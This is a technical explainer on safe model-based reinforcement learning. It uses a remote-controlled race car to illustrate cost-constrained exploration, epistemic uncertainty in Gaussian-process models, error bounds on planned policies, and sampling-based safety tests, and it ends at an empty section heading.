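# Epistemic uncertainty as a constraint in safe model-based reinforcement learning

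## Safe exploration with a learned model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent fits a dynamics model to its observations, which is a function that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and action. It then tests possible behaviour in that model before acting. Safe exploration is the problem of learning in this way, often on a physical machine near obstacles, while keeping harm within a limit from the first attempt.

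A learned model can come with an estimate of where it has too little data. The usual way to make an agent explore is to reward it for visiting those regions. An alternative is to use the estimate as a constraint in planning. An upper limit on uncertainty keeps the agent where the model is reliable, while a lower limit makes it gather a minimum amount of information. Both are called uncertainty constraints.

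### The race car as a decision problem

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their algorithm on a small remote-controlled race car. The car must reach a target position behind an obstacle made of tyres without hitting the tyres hard. Cameras track the car, and a controller sends it commands 60 times a second.

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the car at one instant, seven of them here. The action a is the command, two numbers that one can think of as steering and throttle. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state. An episode is one attempt of T steps, after which someone puts the car back at the start. Between one step and the next the car obeys

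x′ = f(x, a) + w

where f, the true dynamics, is a fixed function that the agent does not know, and w is random noise, drawn afresh at every step.

Each step also yields a reward r and a cost c. On the race car the cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give a plainer example from robot navigation, with a reward that rises as the robot nears its destination and a cost of 1 for every collision. Summing over an episode, and averaging over the noise and the starting state, gives the expected return J_r(π) and the expected cost J_c(π):

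J_r(π) = E[ Σ r(x, a) ],  J_c(π) = E[ Σ c(x, a) ]

The task is then to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Vignola and colleagues set d = 15 for the car, which allows a light brush against a tyre but not a heavy collision.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to keep the cost separate from the reward, which is that the agent then cannot get a high score through harmful behaviour. If the agent instead maximised the reward minus the cost, someone would have to decide how much progress offsets a crash, and a fast enough policy could score well despite crashing.

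### What the cost limit promises

J_c is an average over possible runs, so the limit applies to the policy's average cost and not to each run. Suppose nine runs in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 140. The expected cost is 14, so the policy meets a budget of 15, even though one run in ten exceeds nine times that budget. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to the average. Nobody can observe J_c directly, they add, so in their experiments they estimate it by averaging a finite number of evaluation runs.

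*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the accumulated cost must stay within the threshold with probability one. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) require every state the agent visits to be safe. Their example is a rover collecting samples on Mars, and they object that a guarantee in expectation is not enough where one violation can wreck the machine. The objection applies to the race car too, and Vignola and colleagues list state-by-state safety as future work.

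The choice of cost can narrow the gap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. Over the T+1 states of a run, these costs sum to the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the expected sum is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, so the probability of entering any unsafe state is also at most δ. With discounting, which gives later costs less weight, this holds up to a small error. The converse does not hold, because a policy that enters unsafe states with probability below δ can still exceed the cost limit if the runs where it does so contain many of them.

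Safety theorems in this field usually include another probability, which is easy to confuse with the risk of a bad run. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy they execute satisfies J_c ≤ d. Here δ measures the chance that the learning process as a whole fails, and it does not bound how often a certified policy hits the tyres.

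Safe exploration differs from ordinary constrained learning in requiring J_c(π_n) ≤ d for the policy π_n executed in every episode n. Many CMDP algorithms meet the budget only once they have converged, and guarantee nothing about what happens to the car before then. Under the stricter requirement, staying below the budget in one episode does not permit exceeding it in another. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, criticise guarantees that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, since avoiding a collision in one episode does not undo a crash in an earlier one.

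Wendl and colleagues write that poor performance during learning is tolerable but a breach of safety is not. Cumulative regret measures performance during learning by adding up, over all episodes, how far each policy's return fell short of the best safe policy's. Simple regret counts only the shortfall of the policy the algorithm outputs at the end. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck and Munos (2008) proved that for bandit problems, which have a handful of actions and no changing state, the smaller an algorithm's cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be.

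### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The result of a coin flip is aleatoric because no amount of study can settle it in advance. A person who speaks no Swahili has epistemic uncertainty about whether "kichwa" means head or tail, and can resolve it with a dictionary.

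*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that a new, possibly biased coin involves both epistemic uncertainty, about its bias, and aleatoric uncertainty, from the randomness of each flip. If the coin is roughly fair, the standard error of the estimated chance of heads falls from about 0.16 after 10 flips to about 0.016 after 1,000, but the next flip is still as hard to predict.

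For the car, uncertainty from the noise w is aleatoric and uncertainty about f is epistemic. The agent can learn how the tyres grip in a fast turn by turning fast, but no amount of driving will let it predict the small random disturbances from step to step. An agent that mistook these disturbances for ignorance of f would keep returning to the noisiest part of the floor and learn nothing there.

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding an input feature can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible without it. For example, the car's commands and camera readings both arrive late, so the effect of an earlier command would look like noise to a model given only the latest reading. Vignola and colleagues give their model a window of recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all, which should make some of that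 apparent noise predictable.

### Gaussian processes and plausible models

To use epistemic uncertainty in a constraint, the agent needs a number for it at every state and action. Theoretical work mostly gets that number from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each observation shifts the distribution towards functions that pass close to the observed value. For an input z = (x, a), the mean μ(z) of the updated distribution serves as the prediction of f(z), as *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) explains, and the standard deviation σ(z) is the epistemic uncertainty about that prediction. When the state has several coordinates, each gets its own process.

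How far an observation at one input informs the prediction at another depends on the kernel k, a similarity function that the designer chooses. After a single observation at z₁, with noise variance σ_w²,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ_w²)

If k(z, z) = 1 everywhere and σ_w² = 0.01, one observation at z₁ reduces σ there from 1 to about 0.1. At an input whose similarity to z₁ is 0.5, σ drops only to about 0.87, and where the similarity is zero it stays at 1. A hundred observations at z₁ reduce σ there to about 0.01, while the noise's standard deviation stays at 0.1. So σ behaves as epistemic uncertainty should. Because the formula for σ does not contain the observed outcome, a planner can also calculate beforehand how much visiting an input would reduce σ.

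A multiple of σ on either side of μ gives a confidence band:

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β σ(z) for every z

The plausible models are all the functions that lie inside the band everywhere. A model is well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f lies inside the band at all inputs and in all episodes at once. In that case f is one of the plausible models, so whatever holds for every plausible model also holds for the real car. Worst-case safety depends on this step. A band wide enough to allow the car to do anything is perfectly calibrated, but no plan that moves the car would pass a safety test against it.

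The difficulty is in β. Vignola and colleagues use

β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ)) )

where m is the number of state coordinates and γ is the information gain, the largest reduction in uncertainty that the observations so far could have produced. B is an assumed bound on how far and how sharply the true dynamics depart from the initial guess (formally, a bound on the norm of the difference in the function space that belongs to the kernel). For seven coordinates and δ = 0.05 the square root alone exceeds 3.4, even with γ at zero.

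Practice is often less rigorous. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined a popular family of algorithms that use Gaussian processes to tune controllers safely. As far as they know, every earlier implementation had replaced the justified β with a constant, usually 2. This forfeits the guarantee, and in their numerical experiments the true function did leave the band. They think this can be fixed, because a valid bound exists that is only slightly wider than the rule of thumb. B is a harder problem, because engineers currently have no way to derive it from what they normally know about a machine.

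Overestimating B makes the agent over-cautious, while underestimating it may make the agent unsafe, as *PACSBO* (2024) notes. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound from data, with a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate, but the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) still calls the problem largely unsolved. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a bound on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. An engineer can often get this limit from physics or a good simulator. It is still an assumption, but someone who knows the machine can assess whether it is reasonable.

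A deep ensemble replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks trained on the same task from different starting weights, and uses their disagreement as σ. Vignola and colleagues used one on the car because the computation a Gaussian process requires grows with the cube of the number of data points. However, their theorems do not cover ensembles, which also have weaknesses of their own.

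### Why the agent needs a safe start

The agent must be given both B and the Lipschitz constant, as well as an initial policy. If the car has no data and no assumptions, it is equally plausible that the throttle drives it forwards or backwards, and with tyres on both sides no setting is safe in both cases. Murali and colleagues state formally that at time zero the agent cannot certify any state as safe, so nothing constrains its first action. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, state that learning without violations is impossible unless the agent starts with a set of safe actions. Stradi and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Bernasconi and co-authors with showing that even simple bandit problems require such knowledge for an algorithm to stay safe and still approach the best safe reward.

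Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed how much it helps to know a safe policy in advance when there are finitely many states and actions. If the agent has a policy that keeps strictly below the budget, it can learn with no violations, with high probability, while its cumulative regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. If such a policy exists but the agent does not have it, their algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long learning continues. This second guarantee is much weaker, because the constant could be large enough to allow several car crashes.

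The known policy's expected cost, c₀, must be strictly below the budget, d. Their violation-free algorithm repeats this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, and only then considers other policies. The regret bound contains the factor 1/(d − c₀), so a starting policy that barely meets the budget leaves little room for exploration and slows learning. Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that some dependence on this margin is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps violations low enough.

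In many applications the safe policy is to do nothing. A parked car, for example, avoids collisions but yields little data about cornering. For the hardware test, Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre driving policy and calibrated their model on them. Wendl and colleagues also allow the starting knowledge to come from a simulator, provided someone can bound how far the simulator departs from reality.

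The set of certified policies then has to grow, because the best policy may lie outside it. As and colleagues describe how data from policies already known to be safe reduce σ, so that the plausible models' predictions for neighbouring policies converge and some of those policies pass the safety test. Pursuing reward does not necessarily start this process. Hard braking on open floor brings the car no closer to its goal, but it may provide the data needed to certify a fast line past the tyres. Where σ is large, the plausible models' predictions differ, and in some of them the car may hit the tyres.

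The agent must explore what it does not know without being harmed. A better algorithm can ease this conflict but cannot always remove it. Sridharan and Yoo define a quantity that measures, in each round, how much pursuing low loss conflicts with learning about the constraint from inside the safe set. They prove that where the long-run average of this quantity stays large, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret down to zero.

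## How model uncertainty bounds the error of a plan

The agent chooses a policy by testing it in a model, but the car then drives under the true dynamics. The higher the model's epistemic uncertainty at the states and actions the policy visits, the further the real cost and return can be from the predicted ones. One inequality makes this precise, and both kinds of uncertainty constraint are based on it.

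### Accumulated uncertainty

Let g be any quantity between 0 and G_max that the car collects at each step, such as the reward or the cost. J_g(π, f) is the expected total of g under the true dynamics f, and J_g(π, μ) is the expected total in a simulation that replaces f with the nominal model μ, the Gaussian process's mean prediction. The noise and the starting states have the same distribution in both.

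Vignola and colleagues combine the standard deviations for the m state coordinates into a single number,

s(z) = √( σ₁(z)² + … + σ_m(z)² )

and add it up along the simulated trajectory to get the policy's accumulated uncertainty:

J_s(π, μ) = E[ Σ s(x, π(x)) ]

A policy that keeps to well-travelled floor has a low J_s, and one that takes a fast turn for which there are no data has a high one. The agent can calculate J_s before the car moves, since it needs only the current model. The inequality is then

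|J_g(π, f) − J_g(π, μ)| ≤ λ J_s(π, μ),  with λ = G_max T β / σ_w

As before, T is the number of steps, β is the multiplier that sets the width of the confidence band, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. The proof has three steps.

### Swapping the models one step at a time

Comparing the real and simulated trajectories directly is awkward because they may be far apart after a few steps. The proof therefore uses a series of mixed runs. In run k, the car follows μ for the first k steps and f for the rest, so run 0 is entirely real and run T is entirely simulated.

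Runs k and k+1 differ in a single transition. Both reach the same state x_k under μ and collect the same g there. From x_k, one moves on according to f and the other according to μ, and afterwards both follow f. Let V_{k+1}(x) be the expected total of g still to come from state x at step k+1, under f. Writing z_k for x_k together with the action that π takes there, the difference between the two runs is the difference in V at the next state. Adding up these differences from run 0 to run T cancels everything in between:

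J_g(π, μ) − J_g(π, f) = Σ E[ V_{k+1}(μ(z_k) + w) − V_{k+1}(f(z_k) + w) ]

The sum goes from k = 0 to T − 1. Vignola and colleagues take this identity from *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023), which contains a proof. In *SOMBRL* (2025), Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues use the term "simulation lemmas" for results of this type, in which the policy stays fixed while the dynamics change.

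Swapping f and μ gives the same formula with the states drawn from the car's real trajectory. The final inequality therefore also holds with J_s(π, f), the uncertainty along that trajectory, on the right-hand side. The agent cannot calculate this bound in advance, but proofs about learning speed use it because the data come from the real trajectory.

### What the noise contributes

Each term in the sum compares the average of V over two distributions of possible next states. The noise is the same in both, so they have the same shape, but their centres are Δ = ‖f(z_k) − μ(z_k)‖ apart. When Δ is small compared with σ_w, the distributions largely overlap, so the average of V cannot differ much between them. Without noise, even a tiny Δ could change V a lot, because the car might just miss a tyre in the simulation and hit it in reality.

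Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, proved the lemma that puts a number on this. V lies between 0 and T·G_max, and for such a function their result implies that the two averages differ by at most

T G_max · min(Δ/σ_w, 1)

If the model's prediction is off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the expected remaining total changes by at most a tenth of its largest possible value. (*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* reprints the lemma with σ_w² in place of σ_w, a slip that would make the bound ten times larger at σ_w = 0.1.)

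This works even if V is not smooth, so it suits collision costs that jump from 0 to 1 on contact. The alternative drops the Gaussian assumption and requires Lipschitz continuity of the dynamics, policies, rewards and costs, so that a small error in the state has a limited effect later. Vignola and colleagues warn that the number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with T. If each step can multiply an error by 1.5, ten steps can multiply it by about 58, and a hundred steps by more than 10¹⁷. In the Gaussian version, λ grows only in proportion to T.

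The Gaussian version requires the noise to have the same known spread in every state coordinate. Its λ also grows without limit as σ_w goes to zero, so for a nearly noiseless machine the inequality is almost useless unless the model is nearly exact.

### What calibration contributes

Δ is unknown because it depends on f, but if the model is well calibrated, the error in each coordinate is at most β times that coordinate's standard deviation. Combining the coordinates gives Δ ≤ β s(z_k). Each term of the sum is then at most T G_max β s(z_k)/σ_w, and these bounds add up to λ J_s(π, μ). If f lies outside the band, J_s no longer limits the error.

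The argument assumes only that f lies in the band, so it holds for every plausible model. Each plausible model therefore predicts a total within λJ_s(π, μ) of the nominal prediction, and any two of these totals differ by at most 2λJ_s(π, μ). An earlier version by As and colleagues has the factor 1 + √m, about 3.6 for the car's seven state coordinates, instead of 2.

The quantity g can also be s itself. Vignola and colleagues use this to show that

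J_s(π, μ) ≤ (1 + λ_s) J_s(π, f)

where λ_s is λ with the largest possible value of s in place of G_max. A policy that passes through a lot of uncertainty in simulation must therefore pass through at least a fixed fraction of it in reality. Otherwise an agent could keep choosing trips that are informative only in its own faulty model.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose an episode has T = 10 steps, with G_max = 1, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1. Then

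λ = 1 × 10 × 2 / 0.1 = 200

To guarantee that the predicted total is within 1 of the true total, J_s must be at most 1/200 = 0.005. Both totals lie between 0 and 10, so the error is at most 10 whatever J_s is. The inequality improves on this trivial bound only when J_s is below 0.05.

A J_s of 0.005, spread evenly over ten steps, allows an uncertainty of 0.0005 per step, which is 1/200 of the noise standard deviation σ_w. After n observations at the same input, a Gaussian process's standard deviation is roughly σ_w/√n. Reaching 0.0005 in a single state coordinate would therefore take about 40,000 observations at each of the ten inputs, and beating the trivial bound would take about 400. Observations at similar inputs also help, so the real number could be much smaller. Reducing the noise would not lower the count, because σ_w appears in both the uncertainty and λ and cancels out.

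Some of the bound's slack comes from two sources that are easy to identify. First, the proof uses T·G_max as the limit on the remaining total at every step, even though fewer steps remain each time. Over ten steps, these limits add up to 100 in units of G_max, but 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45 is enough. Second, the overlap of two Gaussian distributions gives a factor of about 0.4 in front of Δ/σ_w when the shift is small. With evenly spread uncertainty, correcting both raises the permitted J_s from 0.005 to about 0.028.

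Most of the remaining gap between the bound and the actual error comes from assuming the worst at every step. The bound assumes that the model errs by the full width of the band each time, always in the harmful direction, and that the total over the remaining steps changes as sharply as possible with the state at that point. A car in the middle of an empty floor is far from this worst case.

A sharper lemma by Kakade and colleagues partly accounts for this. It replaces the maximum total cost with the root-mean-square of the total cost under the true dynamics, and it limits how far the true cost can exceed the predicted one, which is the direction that matters for safety. If that root-mean-square is 1 out of a possible 10 and the model error is the same at every step, the bound is ten times smaller. However, the bound depends on the true dynamics, so an agent cannot simply calculate it beforehand.

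In practice researchers do not use λ directly. In theory, the threshold on J_s in the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues is ε/(2λ), where ε is the shortfall in return they accept. With ε = 1, the threshold in the example is 0.0025. They write that the theoretical value is hard to estimate, so they tune the threshold by experiment. The inequality still justifies using J_s, since it guarantees that a plan's error approaches zero as J_s does, but a tuned threshold lacks the guarantee of the calculated one.

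### Four uses of accumulated uncertainty

A planner can add J_s to its objective or subtract it, or it can bound J_s from above or below.

J_s becomes an exploration bonus when it is added to the return. Sukhija and colleagues maximise J_r(π, μ) + λJ_s(π, μ), which by the inequality is never less than the true return. This is optimistic, because the sum is at least as high as the policy's return under any plausible model. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi and Berkenkamp, 2020) describes an older method that searches for the best policy and the most favourable plausible model together, treating the model's possible error as an extra set of controls. Sukhija and colleagues object that this adds one control for every state coordinate. The race car would go from two controls to nine, whereas a bonus requires only the nominal model.

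With a bonus weight of zero, the planner is greedy and maximises only the nominal return. Curi and Berkenkamp argue that most earlier algorithms explore too little because their planning ignores epistemic uncertainty. At the other extreme, As and colleagues optimise J_s alone during an initial exploration phase and use the reward only after that phase ends.

With a minus sign, J_s is a penalty, and J_r(π, μ) − λJ_s(π, μ) is never more than the true return. This suits an agent that has to learn from a fixed set of data and cannot go out to check its guesses. The same pessimism can protect the cost budget d. If J_c(π, μ) + λJ_s(π, μ) ≤ d, the true expected cost is within budget too. Rearranged, this condition reads

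J_s(π, μ) ≤ (d − J_c(π, μ)) / λ

which is an upper limit on accumulated uncertainty. The more room the predicted cost leaves below the budget, the more uncertainty the limit allows. Other upper limits use a fixed threshold, or apply to single states and actions instead of whole trajectories.

A lower limit instead requires J_s(π, μ) to reach a threshold. This limit does not ensure safety, which needs a separate constraint. The agent can stop exploring once no safe policy reaches a threshold of ε/(2λ), because the inequality then implies that the nominal model predicts the return of every safe policy to within ε/2.

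### Three policies compared

Suppose three policies have passed the safety test. In the nominal model, A has a return of 10 and a J_s of 0.2, B has 9 and 0.6, and C has 4 and 1.5. The table shows which policy each planner picks, where b is the weight of the bonus or penalty.

| Use of J_s | Objective | Constraint on J_s | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | J_r | none | A |
| Bonus | J_r + b·J_s | none | A for b below 2.5, B from 2.5 to about 5.6, C above |
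| Penalty | J_r − b·J_s | none | A for every b |
| Upper limit | J_r | at most 0.3 | A |
| Lower limit | J_r | at least 0.5 | B |

With the bonus, the choice switches from A to B at b = 2.5, where 10 + 0.2b = 9 + 0.6b, and from B to C at b ≈ 5.6, where 9 + 0.6b = 4 + 1.5b. At the theoretical weight of 200, C scores far higher than A and B, even though its return is less than half of either's. A weight large enough for the guarantee can thus lead to nearly pure exploration until J_s is very small.

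The upper limit of 0.3 does not change the greedy choice. Raising it to 1 would make B available, but the planner would still pick A for its higher return. In general, an upper limit either leaves the greedy policy in place or replaces it with one that has less accumulated uncertainty. An upper limit can therefore permit exploration, but the agent needs a separate incentive to explore.

A lower limit has the opposite effect. The planner keeps the greedy policy if it is informative enough, and otherwise picks the policy with the highest return among those that are informative enough. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change this choice, but the bonus weights at which the planner switches policies would be ten times larger. With a lower limit, the planner can also select policies that it would not select with any bonus. If B's return were 8 instead of 9, either A or C would beat it at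 every bonus weight, but the planner would still pick B with a lower limit of 0.5.

The bonus and the lower limit also respond differently to new data. Suppose a few runs of B reduce its J_s to 0.45 and nothing else changes. With a weight of 3, the bonus had favoured B, at 10.8 against 10.6 for A. Now B scores 10.35, so the agent goes back to A. With the lower limit still at 0.5, only C qualifies, and the agent must accept a return of 4 to continue exploring. A fixed lower limit can therefore force the agent to accept lower returns as learning proceeds, until no safe policy meets the limit and the agent drops it.

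"Constraining epistemic uncertainty" can mean setting either a lower or an upper limit on it. In their abstract, Vignola and colleagues use it to mean the lower limit, which replaces the exploration bonus in their algorithm. They mention that reversing the inequality would suit learning from a fixed data set, where the agent should stay close to that data.

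## Requiring safety under every plausible model

An upper limit on J_s treats all ignorance alike, whether or not there is a tyre nearby. A more direct test of safety is to work out what a policy could cost under each model that the data still allow, and to require the highest of these costs to stay within the budget:

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d, where f ranges over all plausible models

Requiring safety under every plausible model is pessimistic, because a policy fails if it is unsafe under even one of them. If the learned model is well calibrated, the plausible models include the true dynamics, so every policy that passes is safe.

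### Dangerous and harmless ignorance

The table lists four policies for the race car in the ten-step episode from the previous section, where the cost is at most 1 per step. The budget is d = 1, and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Policy | Accumulated uncertainty J_s | Cost in the nominal model | Highest cost in any plausible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drive past the tyres | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
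| Fast turn beside the tyres | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Spin on open floor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on drive into the tyres | 0.002 | 5 | 5.1 |

The nominal model predicts that the fast turn is as safe as the slow drive. But the car has rarely cornered fast, so some plausible models give it less grip and predict that it would slide into the tyres. The worst-case constraint therefore rejects the turn, even though the nominal model predicts that it would go well.

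The spin is as uncertain as the turn. The plausible models predict different stopping places for the car, but it does not reach the tyres in any of them, so the worst-case constraint allows the spin. An upper limit of 0.05 on J_s would forbid the spin. Without a separate limit on cost, however, the limit on J_s would permit the head-on drive, because the model predicts its bad outcome very accurately.

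Allowing the spin also helps the set of certified policies grow, because a few spins may rule out the models in which the fast turn goes wrong.

### Why the maximum is out of reach

Testing one policy exactly requires searching an infinite set of functions, because a plausible f can take any value inside the band at every state and action. An error early in the run also changes where the car is when later errors occur. The agent would have to repeat the search for each policy it considers. Wendl and colleagues call this maximisation intractable. As and colleagues assume the exact maximum in their safety proof for ACTSAFE, but have to approximate it in practice.

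One could adapt the method of Curi and Berkenkamp, which treats the model's error as extra controls, by letting an imaginary opponent use those controls to steer the car into the tyres. However, an incomplete search is more dangerous here than in optimistic planning, where missing the best plausible model means overlooking a promising policy. If a pessimistic planner misses the worst plausible model, it underestimates the cost and may send the car into the tyres. To preserve the guarantee, an approximation must therefore overestimate the cost if it errs at all.

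Earlier algorithms took the worst case over a handful of neural networks. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) simulated a trajectory with each network, took the highest predicted cost at each step, and added up these costs. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) instead added up the costs along each network's trajectory and took the highest total. If one network predicts a collision at step 3 and another at step 7, the first method counts two collisions and the second counts one. The second method is closer to the worst-case constraint because the real car obeys the same f throughout.

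Neither method comes with a guarantee. As, Krause and Sukhija assume that the true dynamics are among the models considered, and acknowledge that this is hard to verify in many real settings. A few networks will almost never include the exact true dynamics, so a guarantee needs a bound on how far the nearest network is from them.

### Adding a penalty to the cost

The previous section's condition J_c(π, μ) + λ J_s(π, μ) ≤ d avoids the search altogether. Its left-hand side does not depend on f and is never less than the highest cost in any plausible model. (The G_max in λ is here C_max, the highest possible cost of one step.) Both terms are expected totals along the same simulated trajectory, which means that the agent can combine them step by step:

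J_c(π, μ) + λ J_s(π, μ) = E[ Σ ( c(x, a) + λ s(x, a) ) ]

The agent plans using only the nominal model, with a cost that is higher where the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues note that standard methods for estimating long-run costs work on this inflated cost without modification. They use this cost to decide when a car must hand control to a cautious fallback policy.

The penalty is conservative. With λ = 200, as in the previous section's example, the slow drive has a penalised cost of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and passes. The fast turn has a penalised cost of 20.3 and the harmless spin 20, both about twice the highest cost that any ten-step run can have. Like a fixed upper limit on J_s, the penalty rejects the harmless spin along with the fast turn, because it depends on how uncertain the model is and not on what the uncertainty could lead to.

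Longer tasks make this worse. Wendl and colleagues consider episodes of unlimited length in which later costs count for less, and a discount factor of 0.99 replaces T with 99. Their formula also uses the looser factor 1 + √m. For the race car's seven state coordinates, with the other values unchanged, λ is then about 7,200.

Penalties of this sort are older than these formulas. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to several earlier papers, two of them from 2017. They adapted an analysis of learning from fixed data, which had dealt only with rewards, and proved that a policy within budget under the penalised cost is also within budget in reality. For problems with S states and A actions, their penalty for an action that the agent has tried v times in a given state is proportional to

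√( (S / 8v) · ln(4SA/δ) )

On a grid with 100 cells, four moves and δ = 0.05, this is about 11.4/√v. The agent would need about 130 visits to each combination of cell and move to reduce it to 1, and about 13,000 to reduce it to 0.1.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty this large may leave no policy within the budget. In practice they replaced the formula with κ/√v and adjusted the scale κ after every episode, raising it when the measured cost was over the budget and lowering it when it was under. This keeps the penalty from becoming prohibitive, but κ falls as long as the agent is safe and rises only after a violation. The theorem does not cover the adjusted penalty.

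### Testing a policy on sampled models

SBSRL, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, keeps the separate models and makes their number finite. Before learning starts, it draws N functions f⁽¹⁾, …, f⁽ᴺ⁾ at random from the Gaussian process. A policy counts as safe if

J_c(π, f⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every i from 1 to N

where Δ_ζ is a safety margin. (Another constraint, a lower limit on J_s, makes the agent explore.) The spin on open floor passes this test as long as none of the sampled cars hits the tyres, however much their paths differ.

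Each sample is a complete function that stays the same throughout a run, so a car with poor grip in some state at step 3 still has poor grip if it returns to that state at step 8. Methods that take the worst case separately at every step lose this consistency, and their predictions spread out too far. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a simulated car changing lanes. With a step-by-step method, the region of possible positions grew exponentially and became extremely conservative within 14 steps. With enough sampled functions, the sampling method could predict all 51 steps of the manoeuvre and keep the region inside the track.

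### Why one sample is close to the truth

The true dynamics will not be among the samples, but one ζ-close sample is enough. A sample is ζ-close if its prediction for every state coordinate is within ζ of the true value, at all states and actions. Prajapat and colleagues proved how many samples make it likely that at least one is ζ-close, and Vignola and colleagues adapted the result.

For a single coordinate, the small-ball probability is the chance that a random function g, drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. This probability equals e^(−φ(ζ)), where φ(ζ) is the small-ball exponent. The exponent depends on the kernel and grows as ζ shrinks, because g is less likely to stay within a narrower band.

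The sample has to be close to the true dynamics, however, rather than to the mean. Let h be the true dynamics minus the mean. By assumption, its norm is at most B. The sample minus the mean must then be close to h instead of zero, which multiplies the probability by at least e^(−B²/2). For one standard normal number, the density at h + u is e^(−h²/2)·e^(−hu) times the density at u. Over an interval symmetric about zero, the factors e^(−hu) and e^(hu) for opposite values of u average at least 1, so shifting the interval by h multiplies its probability by at least e^(−h²/2). The same holds for random functions, with the norm of h in place of its size.

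SBSRL draws the m coordinates independently, so their probabilities multiply. One complete sample is ζ-close with probability at least

p = e^( −m (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

All N samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^N. To bring this down to δ, one needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

Unlike scenario optimisation, an older way of using samples, this argument does not require the true dynamics to be a random draw from the Gaussian process. Scenario optimisation guarantees that a plan will rarely fail on new draws from the sampling distribution, which is little help with one car whose fixed dynamics may be an unlikely draw.

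### From a close sample to a safe policy

Most samples describe the car poorly, so after each episode SBSRL clips every sample to the new confidence band. It lowers any values above the band to the upper edge and raises any values below it to the lower edge. If the truth is inside the band, clipping never moves a sample further from it, so a ζ-close sample remains ζ-close. The other samples become less extreme, which lets more policies meet the safety requirement. Safety requires only the first clipping, to the band that the agent starts with, but the proof that SBSRL finds a near-optimal policy needs the later ones.

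The margin Δ_ζ covers the distance that remains. The previous section's comparison of real and simulated runs works for any two dynamics functions, and gives

|J_c(π, f⁽ⁱ⁾) − J_c(π, f)| ≤ T C_max E[ Σ ‖f⁽ⁱ⁾(z) − f(z)‖ / σ_w ]

For a ζ-close sample, each of the m coordinates is off by at most ζ, so the distance inside the sum is at most ζ√m. Adding up T such terms yields the margin:

Δ_ζ = ζ √m T² C_max / σ_w

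Now suppose that π meets the constraint on all the samples, and that f⁽ʲ⁾ is the close one. Then

J_c(π, f) ≤ J_c(π, f⁽ʲ⁾) + Δ_ζ ≤ (d − Δ_ζ) + Δ_ζ = d

Which sample is ζ-close is unknown, so the agent has to satisfy the constraint on all of them. The proof requires that the confidence bands contain the truth and that at least one sample is ζ-close. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, so the theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

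The guarantee also holds for all policies at once. A planner that searches thousands of policies tends to find those that look good because of gaps between the sampled models. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the sample close to the true model is close to it everywhere and so predicts the cost of any policy to within Δ_ζ.

The agent also always has a safe policy available. Vignola and colleagues assume that some starting policy has a cost of at most d − Δ under every function in the initial band, and they choose ζ so that Δ_ζ is smaller than Δ. The clipped samples stay inside that band, so the starting policy continues to pass the safety test.

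### How many samples the theorem needs

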